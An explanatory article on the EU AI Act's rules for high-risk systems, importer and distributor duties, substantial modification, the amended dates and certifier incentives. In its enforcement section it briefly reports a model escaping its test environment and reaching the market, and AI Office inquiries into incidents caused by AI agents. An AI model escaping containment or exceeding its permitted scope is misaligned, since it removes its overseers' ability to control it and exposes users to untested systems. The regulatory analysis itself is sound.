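The Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, and safety components of some regulated products. The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment, which is meant to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider then adds the CE mark.

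An importer brings a foreign company's system into the EU market, and a distributor passes a system on without being its provider or importer. The table summarises what they must verify under *Article 23* and *Article 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Subject | Importer | Distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | The provider carried out the required procedure | No separate check |
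| Technical documentation | The provider drew it up | No separate check |
| CE mark, declaration of conformity and instructions | All are present | All are present |
| When it must hold back the system | It has sufficient reason to think the system breaks the rules or the documents are false | It has reason to think the system breaks the rules, from information it already has |

These checks establish that documents exist and that the provider completed certain steps. They don't require the importer or distributor to repeat a test or decide whether the documentation is right. The law says importers must "ensure" a system's conformity, but it defines how they do this by listing the checks. A distributor that has good reason to doubt a system can't ignore that doubt, but the wording gives it little incentive to look for problems.

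The Act defines the CE mark as the provider's own indication that the system meets the requirements. In the notation "A says s", A is the company being assessed, and there may have been no outside testing. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, biometric systems are currently the only listed use that outside certifiers assess. A product that contains a high-risk AI system doesn't automatically need an outside assessment either. An importer can therefore meet all its legal duties while relying entirely on the provider's opinion of its own system.

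### Who is responsible after a change

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. If the company in our example reused its accounts assistant to decide who could borrow money, it would become the provider and need its own conformity assessment. It couldn't just pass on the original developer's documents.

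The original provider is no longer legally responsible as provider of the changed system but has to help the new provider. The amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Such help is far more useful than a CE mark to a company trying to work out which old results still apply. However, the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly said that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

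Suppliers of models and other components must also sign an agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that sets out the information and access they will give. Open-source components are exempt, apart from general-purpose models. Even where the law doesn't require an agreement, the accounts department could ask a supplier to promise notice of changes and the hashes of the versions it tested. A signed bill of materials could supply those hashes.

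A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A company may have to test a fine-tuned model just to find out whether the change was large enough to require a new assessment. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that the EU's AI Office, which helps to enforce the Act, was still preparing guidelines on the question.

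The test is different for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that fine-tune such a model become its provider only in exceptional cases. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the original model's training computation. This threshold is easy to measure, but ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it, even when it removes much of a model's safety training.

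### Dates and early enforcement

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models must document them and inform downstream companies |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties |
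| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses, including those of importers and distributors |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, its seller can keep supplying the same design without new certification until they significantly change it. Someone in 2029 could therefore buy a new copy of a system that has never been through the Act's assessment.

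Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), but on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

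Mondaq describes two groups of requests, a step that comes before any formal proceedings. One covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. As described, neither covered the accuracy of the documentation that developers give to downstream companies.

In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents caused by their agents. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover models still being tested. A Commission official replied that it applies if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

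### Who chooses and pays the tester

Customers have good reasons to rely on certificates despite these gaps. A specialist laboratory may have skills and access to a model that its customers lack. Many customers can also share the cost of one test, as with a registry's trials of agents. The 2026 amendment aims to avoid duplicate testing for the same reason. Formal certification can also clarify which company is responsible when a claim turns out to be false.

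The main concern is that the company under assessment often chooses and pays the certifier, or tests its own product. A certifier that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Even when certifiers are honest, a company can get a bad product certified if it can keep trying. If each certifier wrongly passes a bad product 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, a company that approaches three of them with a bad product has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. The buyer sees only the pass, unless the certifiers share their refusals.

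The EU's medical-device marks show how narrow a certificate can be. Makers of riskier devices hire a private certifier, called a notified body. The German company TÜV Rheinland did this work for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never examined its business records or had the implants inspected. A patient who sued argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the switch.

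In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law of the time gave certifiers no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or examine business records. They had to act only if there were signs that a device might break the rules. The certificate was authentic, but the procedure behind it didn't require anyone to look inside an implant. The current medical-device law requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The scandal is a good reason for buyers to ask what the certifier examined, although one case can't establish how often such certificates are wrong.

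For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the amendment lets bodies already approved under EU product laws, including some medical-device certifiers, assess high-risk AI in those products under certain conditions before they obtain separate approval under the AI Act. This avoids a shortage of certifiers while the new system starts up. But a body that is good at assessing implants may not know how to tell whether a model's original safety score still applies after fine-tuning.
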